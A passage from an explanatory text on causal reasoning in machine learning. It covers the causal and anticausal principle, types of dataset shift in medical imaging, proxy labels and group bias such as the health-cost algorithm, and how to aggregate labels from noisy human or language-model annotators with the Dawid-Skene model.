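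Jin and colleagues ran a larger set of tests on language. The first used description length, the number of bits needed to store data. If the principle holds, the shortest way to describe pairs of causes and effects should be to describe the causes and then the effects given the causes. No program can compute the shortest possible description, so they estimated its length by training models on part of the data and counting the bits needed to encode the next part. They did this for six sets of translated sentences whose original language they knew, and in five, starting from the original gave the shorter description. For English sentences translated into Spanish, the description took 2,080 kilobits starting from the English and 2,427 starting from the Spanish.

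This is weak evidence. For English and French, the description that started from the English was shorter whichever language was the original, which suggests that differences between languages matter too. The figures are also hard to interpret. Describing the Spanish translations took 106 kilobits without the English originals and 2,034 kilobits with them, although knowing the original should shorten the description. These two figures may not be comparable, because Jin and colleagues used one type of model for single texts and another for translation. The totals then mostly reflect which direction was easier for the translation model.

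For a second experiment, they created data by encrypting English sentences, moving each letter 13 places along the alphabet. They then added noise, such as masked or reordered words, to whichever text they had chosen as the effect. Unlabelled data raised BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a reference text, by 38 points in both anticausal tasks but by only 2 and 4 points in the causal ones. The design may have contributed to this large gap. The causal models had to predict text with random errors, which no amount of data makes predictable, while the anticausal models had to predict clean text. The training on unlabelled data also consisted of removing noise from text, which the anticausal tasks required too.

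The third test was a meta-analysis of published results on language tasks. It covered semi-supervised learning and domain adaptation, which here means taking a model trained in one setting and adjusting it with a small labelled set from another.

| Average gain (standard deviation) | Causal tasks | Anticausal tasks | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| From unlabelled data | 0.04 (4.23), 55 results | 1.70 (2.05), 50 results | 0.011 |
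| From domain adaptation | 5.18 (6.57), 22 results | 1.26 (1.79), 11 results | 0.023 |

Both differences are in the direction Jin and colleagues expected. But the gains in causal tasks varied so widely that the direction is a poor guide to any single project. The causal tasks also differ from the anticausal ones in other ways. Many causal tasks, such as parsing and summarisation, require a long or structured output, whereas classifying a review requires only one label. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that uneven research effort and selective publication could have exaggerated the differences.

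The domain-adaptation result is at best indirect evidence for the second prediction, because it measures how much a model improved after training on labels from the new setting. If P(Y | X) had stayed the same in that setting, the original model should already have done fairly well there, leaving less room for improvement. A large gain in causal tasks could therefore be evidence against the prediction as easily as for it.

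### What later work found

Castro and colleagues concluded that unlabelled scans could do little for tasks such as outlining tumours, because these tasks are causal. Researchers have nevertheless used semi-supervised learning widely for them, according to the survey *Learning with Limited Annotations* (2022). *CauSSL* (2023) describes the results as a great success and explains them with a new causal diagram containing two intermediate variables that earlier work left out. Because the diagram was redrawn to fit results that were already known, those results are only a weak test of it, but they do show that the simple prediction is too strong. The principle implies that unlabelled inputs carry no information about P(Y | X) in causal tasks, but Castro and colleagues allowed that they could still help by making an imperfect model less variable or reducing the number of labels it needs.

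The direction may also matter when some labels are wrong. One common method keeps the labels that seem reliable and treats the other examples as unlabelled. *Which is Better for Learning with Noisy Labels* (Yao, Gong and colleagues, 2023) concludes that this method does not help when the inputs cause the label. Modelling how the errors arise works equally well in either direction.

Results are less consistent when the inputs include both causes and effects of the label. *Semi-Supervised Learning under General Causal Models* (2025) compared methods on artificial datasets with seven causal structures. Methods that followed the causal diagram had the clearest advantage on three of the structures, but an ordinary semi-supervised method did best on another.

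*Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) provides the strongest evidence against relying on the second prediction. It covers 16 prediction tasks in areas such as health, employment and education, each with data from several groups or settings. For each task, Nastl and Hardt trained some models only on inputs that probably cause the target and others on every available input. If causal relationships are more stable, the models trained only on probable causes should generalize better to a new setting. In all 16 tasks, the models trained on every input were more accurate in both the original and the new setting, and they lost no more accuracy than the others between the two. Adding inputs that the target causes, such as high blood pressure when predicting diabetes, improved accuracy in new settings.

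Nastl and Hardt do not consider the theory refuted. The theory assumes that the inputs include every direct cause of the target, and it guarantees the best worst-case performance under arbitrarily large changes. In their simulations, causal inputs performed better only when the change was strong. Real tables of personal data often lack important causes. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) attributes the frequent changes in P(Y | X) in such data to missing variables and hidden confounders. In image recognition, by contrast, it finds that changes in the inputs dominate, because people label different images consistently. This fits the principle better, since an annotator who works only from the picture sees the same thing as the model.

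In *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis*, Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 82 studies and found little verification that models designed to learn causal relationships from medical images do so rather than learn stable correlations.

### Types of dataset shift

Dataset shift is any difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is later used on. Castro and colleagues distinguish five types by adding two nodes to the diagram. One is the patient's true anatomy, A, which the image records imperfectly (A → X). The other is the environment, E, which is the hospital or period that the data come from. An arrow from E points to the part of the process that differs. Causal tasks have the chain A → X → Y, and anticausal tasks have Y → A → X.

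| Shift | Task | Arrow | Example | Correctable without new labels? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Causal | E → A | Older patients | Yes, if training covered similar cases |
| Annotation | Causal | E → Y | A different grading policy | No |
| Prevalence | Anticausal | E → Y | A more common disease | Yes |
| Manifestation | Anticausal | E → A | A disease that affects the anatomy differently | Only with strong assumptions |
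| Acquisition | Either | E → X | A different scanner | Often, at least partly |

More than one kind of shift can happen at once. For example, population shift and acquisition shift both occur when a model is trained to outline tumours on high-resolution research scans of mostly older patients and then used on ordinary hospital scans.

The rule of d-separation implies that a shift leaves P(Y | X) unchanged if holding X fixed blocks every path from E to Y. In population shift, the only path is E → A → X → Y, which X blocks, so a radiologist would outline a given scan the same way whichever population it came from. A model too simple to fit all the cases may still need correction. Developers can weight each training example by P_new(x)/P_old(x), estimated from unlabelled images. Weighting does not help with kinds of patients absent from the training set.

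Acquisition shift affects causal and anticausal tasks differently. In a causal task, X also blocks the path E → X → Y, but the model may never have seen such images, and a radiologist may outline a tumour less accurately on a blurry scan. In an anticausal task, X is a collider on the path E → X ← A ← Y. Holding X fixed opens this path, so the same image can imply a different risk of disease on a different scanner. Developers try to make images from different scanners comparable, for example by aligning them and standardising their brightness. This does not require new labels but may not remove every difference.

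In prevalence shift, E affects Y directly, so P(Y | X) changes. P(X | Y) stays the same because Y blocks the path from E to X. If developers know how common the disease is in the new setting, they can weight each training example by P_new(y)/P_old(y). If they don't, they may be able to estimate it from unlabelled images. At the second clinic, 38% of lesions had an irregular border. If p is the share of melanomas, then 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.38, so p = 0.3, and Bayes' rule gives the correct risk of 63% for a lesion with such a border. Unlabelled data can also do harm if developers ignore a difference in prevalence. Castro and colleagues cite experiments by Oliver and colleagues in which semi-supervised learning reduced accuracy when the labelled and unlabelled sets had different class proportions.

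The calculation fails under manifestation shift, because P(X | Y) changes. Suppose only 10% of lesions at the second clinic are melanomas, as at the first, but a third of its harmless moles have irregular borders instead of a fifth. Again 38% of all lesions have irregular borders, but now 21% of those are melanomas. Developers cannot distinguish this case from the one in which the risk is 63% using the border counts alone. They would need biopsy results from the new clinic or a strong assumption about how the disease's appearance had changed.

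Annotation shift also changes P(Y | X) directly, for instance when senior radiologists label the images at one hospital and trainees label them at another. Castro and colleagues see no clear solution without assumptions about how the labelling changed. People may have to relabel some of the images or agree on a common scale.

Choosing the wrong correction can make a model worse, so developers need to know which shift has occurred. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that uses only unlabelled images from the new setting. It estimates the new prevalence, resamples the old images to match it, and checks whether the two sets of images still differ. If no difference remains, it attributes the shift to prevalence. Otherwise, something about the images themselves has changed, and comparing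 the model's outputs before and after resampling shows whether prevalence has changed too.

On chest X-rays, mammograms and photographs of the retina, the method correctly identified prevalence shifts 85% of the time with 500 new images and 95% with 1,000. For acquisition shifts, the average was 89% with 500 images, or 250 examinations for mammograms. When prevalence and image characteristics changed together, it was right 85% of the time with 1,000 images. Roschewitz and colleagues created the prevalence shifts by resampling images according to their labels, which keeps P(X | Y) fixed, but a real change in a hospital's patients may not. The method also cannot distinguish population shift from acquisition shift. It cannot detect a change in annotation policy, because relabelling the same images under new rules does not change the images.

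## Labels that stand in for something else

The simplest diagram of a label is Y* → Y, in which only the target, Y*, and chance affect the label, Y. Most labels have other causes. In the sepsis example, the ward affected whether a patient's chart named the condition. The ward was also one of the model's inputs, X, so the diagram needs an arrow X → Y. Many diagrams also need an arrow G → Y, where G is a person's group, such as their race, sex or age band. With either arrow, two people with the same value of the target can have different chances of getting the label.

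### Recording the wrong thing, or the right thing badly

*More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky, 2022) separates two problems that both look like wrong labels. A construct gap exists when the dataset stores a different quantity from the target, usually because that quantity was easier to get. For instance, a university that wants to predict which applicants will succeed may train its model on grades. Measurement error exists when the dataset stores the right quantity but the instrument measures it inaccurately. The paper's example is the pulse oximeter, a clip that estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood. It missed dangerously low oxygen about three times as often in Black patients as in white patients.

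A construct gap adds a node to the diagram. The target Y* affects another quantity C, which the dataset records as the label Y, so the chain is Y* → C → Y, with further arrows into C from its other causes. Recording C perfectly would not narrow the gap, whereas a better oximeter would reduce the measurement error. One label can have both problems. A sepsis code has a construct gap because it does not record when the sepsis began, and it has measurement error because coders leave it out of many true cases. Li and colleagues list the errors and prejudices of human annotators as a third type.

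Some researchers reserve the term "label bias" for mismatches between the label and the target that differ between groups, and they test for it by comparing how often the two are equal in each group. This test can miss a serious bias. If the records wrongly mark 10% of one group as positive and 10% of another as negative, the labels are right equally often in both, so the test shows no difference even though the errors go in opposite directions.

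### Constant error rates

Let a be the false-positive rate, P(Y = 1 | Y* = 0), and b the false-negative rate, P(Y = 0 | Y* = 1). Suppose that every case has a label and that Y* → Y is the only arrow into Y. Holding Y* fixed then blocks every path between the input and the label, so a and b are the same for every input. By the law of total probability,

P(Y = 1 | x) = (1 − b) P(Y* = 1 | x) + a [1 − P(Y* = 1 | x)]

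= a + (1 − a − b) P(Y* = 1 | x)

Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, prove a general version in which a and b may vary with x.

When the rates a and b are constant, the recorded probability is a linear function of the true probability. If a is 0.05 and b is 0.20, true probabilities of 0.10 and 0.60 become 0.125 and 0.50. The line slopes upwards whenever a + b is below 1, so a model trained on the labels would still rank cases correctly. If a + b equals 1, every case has the same recorded probability and the labels carry no information about the target. If a + b is above 1, the ranking reverses.

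The probabilities themselves are wrong even when the ranking is right. A rule that flags every case above 0.50 would miss one with a true probability of 0.55, because its recorded probability is only 0.46. A developer who knows both error rates can undo the damage:

P(Y* = 1 | x) = [P(Y = 1 | x) − a] / (1 − a − b)

An arrow from X to Y lets the error rates vary with the input, so the ranking can be wrong too. Suppose annotators never mislabel sharp photographs but mislabel 40% of blurry ones, whichever label is correct. A blurry photograph with a true probability of 0.90 has a recorded probability of 0.58, which ranks it below a sharp one at 0.70. Menon and colleagues show that errors of this kind, equally likely in both directions and always below 50%, never move a probability across 0.50. A classifier that only picks the more likely answer can therefore still learn the right rule, but one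 that uses a different threshold may not.

They also prove that the ranking holds under some kinds of uneven error. The main requirement is that the error rates depend on the input only through how uncertain the case is, and are highest where the true probability is near 0.50. That may be true of annotators who struggle mostly with borderline cases, but it isn't true of the blurry photographs, where the annotators made more mistakes on the clearer case.

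### Error rates that differ between groups

Suppose two groups each have a true rate of 0.30. The records contain no false positives, but they capture 80% of true cases in the first group and 40% in the second. The recorded rates are then 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.24 and 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.12. As on the two hospital wards, a model that can tell the groups apart will underrate the second group's risk relative to the first.

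Ranking people by recorded probability also puts some of them in the wrong order. Someone in the second group with a true probability of 0.50 has a recorded probability of 0.20, while someone in the first group with a true probability of 0.30 has a recorded probability of 0.24. Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024) prove in *How to be fair?* that when errors depend only on the target and the group, a straight line relates recorded to true probability within each group. As long as both groups' lines slope upwards, the model ranks people correctly within each group but not necessarily across groups.

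Deleting group membership from the input does not delete the arrow G → Y. What a model learns is an average over the groups that a person with input x might belong to:

P(Y = 1 | x) = Σ_g P(Y = 1 | x, g) P(g | x)

If other inputs reveal the group, the average has only one term and the model reproduces that group's errors. If they reveal nothing about it and the groups are the same size, the model spreads the errors evenly. Both groups in the example would then get an average prediction of 0.18, which is too low by the same amount for each.

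Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases for Fair and Robust Image Analysis*, tested this on medical images. They relabelled a random 25% of one group's diseased patients as healthy, trained ten models on the altered labels and ten on the originals, and tested all of them on correct labels. They repeated the test for eleven combinations of dataset and group. They also trained separate models to predict the group from the images, to measure how clearly the images show it. Their AUROC ranged from 0.64 for sex in retinal photographs to 0.99 for sex in one set of chest X-rays.

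The false labels caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy where this figure was below 0.9. Above 0.9, accuracy for the mislabelled group fell further as the group became easier to identify. This fits the formula. However, all the combinations above 0.9 were chest X-rays and all those below were photographs of skin or the retina, so some other difference between the datasets could explain part of the pattern.

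### Health costs as a label for health needs

The best-known construct gap comes from American hospitals. Health systems use commercial software to choose patients with complex needs for programmes that provide extra appointments and dedicated nurses. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used product. Without using race as an input, it predicted a patient's medical costs for the coming year from the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and past costs.

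Researchers obtained the software's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, and compared them with the patients' later costs and health. Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar costs. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995.

The score failed as a measure of health. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Blood pressure, blood sugar and other clinical measurements also showed that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. To estimate the effect on enrolment, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients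 below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. In the simulation, the Black share of the automatically identified group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

In the diagram, health need affects the care a patient receives, and care determines cost. Race also affects care, through barriers such as transport, time off work and distrust of doctors. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Among patients with equal expected costs, Black patients therefore tend to have greater needs, so even a perfect forecast of cost would underrate their needs.

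Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models that differed only in their label, again without race. For each they looked at the patients in the top 3% of predicted risk:

| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
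| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the Black share of the group, while the other columns changed much less. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would have had little reason to suspect the cost label.

The software's manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. A new label that combined health with cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758, without any other change to the model.

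Doctors, who made the final decisions on enrolment, corrected little of the error. Of the patients they enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random among those with similar scores. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health among those with similar scores would have raised the share to 26.9%.

The number of chronic conditions is a better label than cost, but it is still a proxy for health. A patient needs to see a doctor to get a diagnosis, so if Black patients receive less care, the records may also undercount their illnesses. The true gap in health would then be wider than the measured one. There is also a second construct gap, because the programme should enrol the patients it would help most. Identifying them means estimating the effect of enrolment, but hospitals assume that the sickest patients benefit most.

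### When an extra input makes predictions worse

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that giving a model more inputs can make its predictions worse when the label is a proxy. Developers commonly include every available input because they expect useful information to help and useless information to do no harm. The paper's main example is the risk scores that help American judges decide whether to detain people after an arrest. The target is whether a person will commit another crime, and the label is whether the police will arrest that person again.

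Their diagram, with the letters changed to fit the ones used here, has five nodes:

- N: how heavily the police patrol the person's neighbourhood
- O: past offending
- R: past arrests
- Y*: future offending
- Y: future arrest

Offending leads to arrests, so there are arrows O → R and Y* → Y. Heavier policing also leads to arrests, which adds N → R and N → Y. Past and future offending share hidden causes. The neighbourhood may also affect offending itself, but we assume for now that it does not.

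Adding neighbourhood to a model that already uses past arrests will improve its predictions of future arrests, because of the arrow N → Y. But past arrests are a collider on the path N → R ← O. Of two people with the same arrest record, the one from the heavily policed neighbourhood has probably committed fewer crimes, because it takes fewer crimes to build up a given record there. That person is also less likely to offend in future, but the model gives them a higher score than the other person.

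Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) work out the sizes in the preprint of the study, using linear equations in which every variable has mean 0 and variance 1. Let α be the effect of policing on arrests, γ the effect of offending on arrests, and δ the covariance between past and future offending. Then

Cov(Y*, N | R) = −αγδ

while the covariance of N with future arrests, given past arrests, is positive. With α, γ and δ all equal to 0.4, the two covariances are −0.06 and 0.31. Adding the neighbourhood to the model reduces its mean squared error on arrests from 0.95 to 0.84, but raises its error on offending from 0.98 to 1.14. A model that ignored all inputs and predicted the average for everyone would have an error of 1.

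The general result does not depend on this diagram. Let Ŷ be the prediction of the label from the inputs X and an extra feature N. Compared with a model that uses only X, the mean squared error on the target changes by

E[Var(Y | X)] − E[Var(Y | X, N)] − 2 E[Cov(Ŷ, Y* | X)]

The sum of the first two terms is the improvement in predicting the label. It can't be negative, and it counts here as added error because the extra feature spreads the predictions further apart. The last term can offset this error only if the predictions move with the target. When Ŷ is linear in N, a simple rule is to leave out a feature if, among people with the same other inputs, it is associated with the label and the target in opposite directions. But if the label differs from the target only by independent noise, extra features generally help.

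Using the rule requires knowing the sign of an association with a target that nobody has recorded. In the example, that sign depends on how strongly the neighbourhood affects offending. With the same values as before, the covariance with future offending turns positive once that effect exceeds about 0.09. Leaving the neighbourhood out can still be better when the effect is somewhat larger than this, but the opposite-signs rule no longer guarantees it.

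Zanger-Tishler and colleagues faced the same difficulty with real data. They took 25,918 felony cases from a large US county and trained two models to predict rearrest. One used age and past arrests, and the other also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. They had data on real rearrests but had to simulate offending under a range of assumptions. The model without location was better at predicting offending if, among people of the same age and record, those arrested in heavily policed districts were less likely to offend again. The model with location was better if those people were sufficiently more likely to offend again. Because the offending was simulated, the experiment doesn't show which model a court should use. They cite other research that supports at least the arrow from policing to arrests. It used mobile phone movements to measure speeding and found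 that the chance of a ticket varied between neighbourhoods even for the same amount of speeding.

For health costs, they could check predictions against a measure closer to the target. They used the public version of Obermeyer and colleagues' dataset, which contains artificial records that imitate the real ones, and trained two models to predict cost, one with 150 inputs and one with 128 that left out past costs and demographic details. However many places the programme had, the smaller model found more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year, and it also selected more Black patients. Past costs help to predict future costs partly because they reflect a patient's access to care, the part of the label unrelated to need.

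### Three ways a group can affect the data

A difference between groups in the labels can also come from the target or the input. Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *No Fair Lunch*, set out the possibilities for medical images. They divide an image into the features that the disease causes and the features that reveal the patient's group. In an unbiased dataset, the second kind adds nothing to the prediction once the model knows the first. Three arrows can break this condition, and each has harmless and harmful versions:

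| Mechanism | Arrow | Difference worth learning | Artefact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | G → Y* | Alzheimer's disease is more common in older people | Some racial groups have less access to the skin clinics that supply the images |
| Presentation | G → disease features in X | Breast cancer looks different in men and women because their breast density differs | Some regions send patients for ultrasound at a later stage of disease |
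| Annotation | G → Y | Doctors consider age when they distinguish osteoporosis from similar diseases | A program that extracts labels from radiology reports works better in English than in Spanish |

In the skin clinic example, the association between race and disease comes from selection, not from a direct effect of race on disease. The dataset includes only people who reach a clinic, and reaching a clinic is a collider between race and disease.

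Each mechanism calls for a different response. If a difference is worth learning, ordinary training is appropriate, and the model may need information about the patient's group. Preventing a model from using signs of age in brain scans, for example, would make it worse at predicting Alzheimer's disease. For an artefact in prevalence, developers can collect more data, rebalance the groups or remove information about the group. Jones and colleagues know of no dependable correction for an artefact in presentation other than collecting better images. An artefact in annotation may require relabelling the images, as with annotation shift.

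They suggest deciding which column a difference belongs in by imagining an unbiased setting where hospitals might use the model and asking whether the difference would remain there. This is partly an ethical judgement, and they recommend involving a medical ethicist. The setting has to be imaginary because a real hospital may share the bias. If it also underdiagnoses one group, a model that reproduces the underdiagnosis will appear accurate there.

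### Whether a group difference is real

In the example with recorded rates of 0.24 and 0.12, at least three explanations fit:

| Explanation | True rates | Share of true cases recorded |
|---|---|---|
| The records miss more cases in the second group | 0.30 and 0.30 | 80% and 40% |
| The difference is real and the records are perfect | 0.24 and 0.12 | 100% and 100% |
| The difference is real and the records miss cases equally | 0.30 and 0.15 | 80% and 80% |

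More records of the same kind would not show which explanation is right, because all three can produce the same joint distribution of inputs, groups and labels. The true rates are therefore not identifiable, in the sense used in the first section. Choosing the wrong explanation causes errors in either direction. Dividing the recorded rates by 0.8 and 0.4 gives the right answer under the first explanation, but under the second it would raise the second group's estimated rate from a correct 0.12 to 0.30.

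The records can still rule out some explanations. If they capture exactly 40% of the second group's true cases whatever the input, no subgroup defined by the input can have a recorded rate above 40%, so a rate of 60% in one would refute this version of the first explanation. It would not refute a version in which the share of missed cases varies with the input.

Li and colleagues' experiments show how collecting more labels can mislead. They took census records labelled by whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and treated income as a proxy for a different target, such as whether a person's skills deserve that income. They simulated the target by changing enough women's labels from negative to positive to give men and women equal rates of positive labels. They then used a method that chooses which people to label next, partly to make the model fairer. As the number of labels grew,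 the difference in accuracy between men and women shrank when measured against the recorded labels but grew when measured against the target. The recorded labels also made men look like the disadvantaged group. A similar pattern appeared with real tweets that annotators had labelled for offensive language.

A measurement of the target helps if it does not share the label's errors. Researchers can take a random sample from each group, apply a better test to everyone in it, and estimate a and b directly. The sample has to include people whose recorded label is negative, because the missed cases are among them. Among 1,000 such people in the second group, the better test would find about 205 true cases under the first explanation, none under the second and 34 under the third.

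The better test must not have its own arrow from G. A blood test for everyone in the sample might qualify, but extra diagnoses from the same doctors would not if those doctors overlook illness in one group. The sample can be much smaller than a training set. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues point out that too few true labels to train a model may still be enough to show which inputs improve the model's predictions of the target. Where nobody can measure the target, as with unreported crime, developers have to assume error rates, which they can vary in a sensitivity analysis.

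## Labels given by human and machine annotators

Many training labels come from annotators, who may be people or language models. Errors in these labels depend on the annotator, what the annotator is shown and the instructions given. Developers rarely have the correct answers to check the labels against, but they can have several annotators label the same example and compare the results.

### Annotators and instructions in the diagram

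Suppose radiologists label chest X-rays "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". The diagram for one label has five nodes:

- Y*: whether the patient has pneumonia
- X: the X-ray image
- A: the annotator, including their training and habits
- I: the instructions
- Y: the recorded label

The arrows are Y* → X, X → Y, A → Y and I → Y. There is no arrow from Y* to Y because the radiologist's only information about the disease comes from the image.

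Instructions matter especially when the annotator is a language model. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that people fill gaps in a codebook (the written rules for labelling) through training, discussion and unwritten conventions, while a model relies much more on the text. In the paper's two applications, researchers traced common errors to particular passages in the codebook. Rewriting those passages reduced the errors. Some clarifications helped several models and others only one, so the effect of I on Y depends on A.

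### Three assumptions about errors

To compare assumptions about errors, we can redraw the diagram with a node M that equals 1 if the annotator makes a mistake. The target Y* and M determine the label Y, so the arrows into Y are now Y* → Y and M → Y. The common assumptions differ in which arrows point into M. As in the previous section, a is the false-positive rate and b is the false-negative rate.

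| Assumption | Arrows into M | Error rates | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | None | a = b, the same for every image | Clicking the wrong button |
| Class-dependent noise | Y* → M | a and b can differ, but each is constant | A cautious radiologist who reports pneumonia too often |
| Input-dependent noise | X → M, usually with Y* → M | a and b vary with the image | Radiologists who miss faint pneumonias |

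In each case, adding an arrow A → M lets the rates differ between annotators. When there are more than two classes, the rates form a transition matrix with an entry for each combination of target and recorded label.

*Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning under a Structural Causal Model* describes class-dependent noise as the most widely used assumption. This assumption lets developers estimate the noise rates from anchor points, which are inputs whose target is certain. If 90% of the X-rays that definitely show pneumonia have the label, then b is 0.10 for all X-rays. Under input-dependent noise, this estimate would probably be too low, because the cases that are certain tend to be easy to label.

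### The Dawid-Skene model

In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene proposed a way to estimate annotators' error rates without any correct answers. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) describes their original problem as estimating patients' true responses from recorded answers. Their model assumes class-dependent noise, with separate rates for each annotator, and that annotators err independently given the target. If π is the share of X-rays with pneumonia, the probability of three votes is

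P(y₁, y₂, y₃) = π P(y₁ | Y* = 1) P(y₂ | Y* = 1) P(y₃ | Y* = 1) + (1 − π) P(y₁ | Y* = 0) P(y₂ | Y* = 0) P(y₃ | Y* = 0)

*Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) points out that this is a naive Bayes model, a standard classifier that treats pieces of evidence as independent of one another given the class.

Suppose 30% of patients have pneumonia. Radiologist 1 misses 10% of pneumonias and reports pneumonia in 5% of healthy patients. Radiologists 2 and 3 are wrong 30% of the time in both directions. For one X-ray, only radiologist 1 votes "pneumonia". The majority vote is "no pneumonia", but the probabilities of these votes are

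- with pneumonia: 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0243
- without pneumonia: 0.7 × 0.05 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.0172

By Bayes' rule, the patient has pneumonia with probability 0.0243 / (0.0243 + 0.0172), or 59%. The more reliable radiologist outweighs the other two.

In practice nobody knows the rates in advance, so Dawid and Skene estimated them with an algorithm called expectation-maximisation. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives the same updates for language models:

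1. Start by treating the majority vote as the target.
2. Estimate π and each annotator's error rates on that basis.
3. Use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of pneumonia for each X-ray.
4. Estimate the rates again, counting an X-ray with a probability of 0.6 as 0.6 of a pneumonia and 0.4 of a healthy case. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the numbers settle.

With a large number of X-rays, the first round gives these estimates:

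| | False-positive rate: true | First estimate | False-negative rate: true | First estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist 1 | 5% | 6% | 10% | 22% |
| Radiologists 2 and 3 | 30% | 22% | 30% | 19% |

The majority vote makes the two weaker radiologists look more accurate than they are, because whenever they agree, their label wins. With these estimated rates, the X-ray above has only a 27% chance of showing pneumonia. Further rounds move the estimates towards the true rates and the probability towards 59%.

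### When votes reveal the error rates

The votes can determine the error rates only if there are enough of them. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, set out the conditions for yes-or-no labels under the Dawid-Skene assumptions. Counting shows why one or two annotators are usually not enough:

| Votes available | Proportions the data provide | Unknowns | Identifiable? |
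|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator | 1 | 3 | No |
| Two annotators | 3 | 5 | No |
| Two annotators, two groups of cases | 6 | 6 | Yes, if the target is more common in one group |
| Three annotators | 7 | 7 | Yes |

With two annotators, there are four pairs of votes. Their proportions must add up to 1, so only three are free. The five unknowns are π and two error rates for each annotator. A second group of cases adds three free proportions but only one unknown, its own π, as long as the annotators' error rates are the same in both groups. An arrow from group to label would violate that condition.

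Equal counts do not guarantee a solution, but the equations in the last two rows have a unique one if every annotator's votes carry some information and developers assume that at least one particular annotator does better than chance. Without that second condition, developers could swap the two classes throughout and fit the votes equally well.

Hanada and Futami tested how the approach affects calibration. A model is well calibrated if events it gives a probability of 80% happen about 80% of the time. Using American income data, they simulated annotators with constant error rates and adjusted existing models to fit the votes. Adjusting to the average vote raised the calibration error from 6.6 to 9.2 percentage points, while adjusting to votes corrected for the estimated error rates reduced it to 0.8. The simulation satisfied the method's assumptions by design.

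### Errors that annotators share

In the radiologists' diagram, the image is a common cause of all the votes. Holding Y* fixed does not block the path Y₁ ← X → Y₂, so the votes are independent given the target only if X-rays with the same target all get the same kinds of errors. A misleading cue in the image violates this condition, as it would if 10% of healthy patients had a harmless scar that every radiologist mistook for pneumonia.

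Shared instructions can also lead annotators to make the same mistakes. A rule such as "label any white patch as pneumonia" makes every annotator respond to the same misleading feature, even though the instructions, I, cannot create an association by themselves when they are the same for the whole dataset. Language models used as annotators may also share training data, which adds a common cause of A₁ and A₂, and using the same model three times amounts to having one annotator.

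Shared errors, such as those caused by the scars, make agreement between annotators weaker evidence that a label is correct. Suppose three radiologists read X-rays from 1,000 patients, 300 of whom have pneumonia. Each radiologist independently catches 80% of the pneumonia cases and wrongly flags 10% of the healthy patients. If the false positives are also independent, all three radiologists flag about 154 patients with pneumonia and one without, so a unanimous "pneumonia" is right more than 99% of the time. If the scars cause all the false positives, the three radiologists still agree on those 154 patients but also wrongly flag the same 70 healthy ones. A unanimous "pneumonia" is then right only 69% of the time, although each radiologist is as accurate as before.

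The Dawid-Skene model would mistake most of the scars for pneumonia:

| | True value | Dawid-Skene estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients with pneumonia | 30% | 36% |
| False-positive rate | 10% | 0.5% |
| False-negative rate | 20% | 15% |

These estimates reproduce the proportion of every combination of votes exactly, so no one could detect the mistake from the three radiologists' votes. With a fourth radiologist, there would be 15 proportions and nine unknowns, so a poor fit would show that something was wrong.

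Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, prove that when annotators have a lasting shared bias, treating their votes as independent can produce ever greater confidence in a wrong label as votes accumulate. They recommend considering after each vote whether the annotators share a bias, and switching to a different kind of check when another vote would look the same whether the label was right or wrong.

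Another approach is to model the dependence. In *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) add a term for each pair of annotators that measures how strongly their votes depend on each other. They prove that methods assuming independence can keep making errors even with unlimited annotators who are all better than chance. With six language models as annotators, their most flexible model beat a weighted majority vote by 90% to 82% at judging whether a passage answers a question, and by 68% to 61% at spotting incorrect summaries.

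### Using the input to correct the labels

Many datasets store only one label per example, so developers cannot compare annotators. *Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning under a Structural Causal Model* presents a method called CausalNL that uses the inputs instead. Its main example is photographs of house numbers. The target, the digit on the house, affects the photograph. So do hidden features V, such as lighting, camera angle and font. Both the photograph and the target affect the recorded label. The joint distribution is

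P(x, y, y*, v) = P(y*) P(v) P(x | y*, v) P(y | y*, x)

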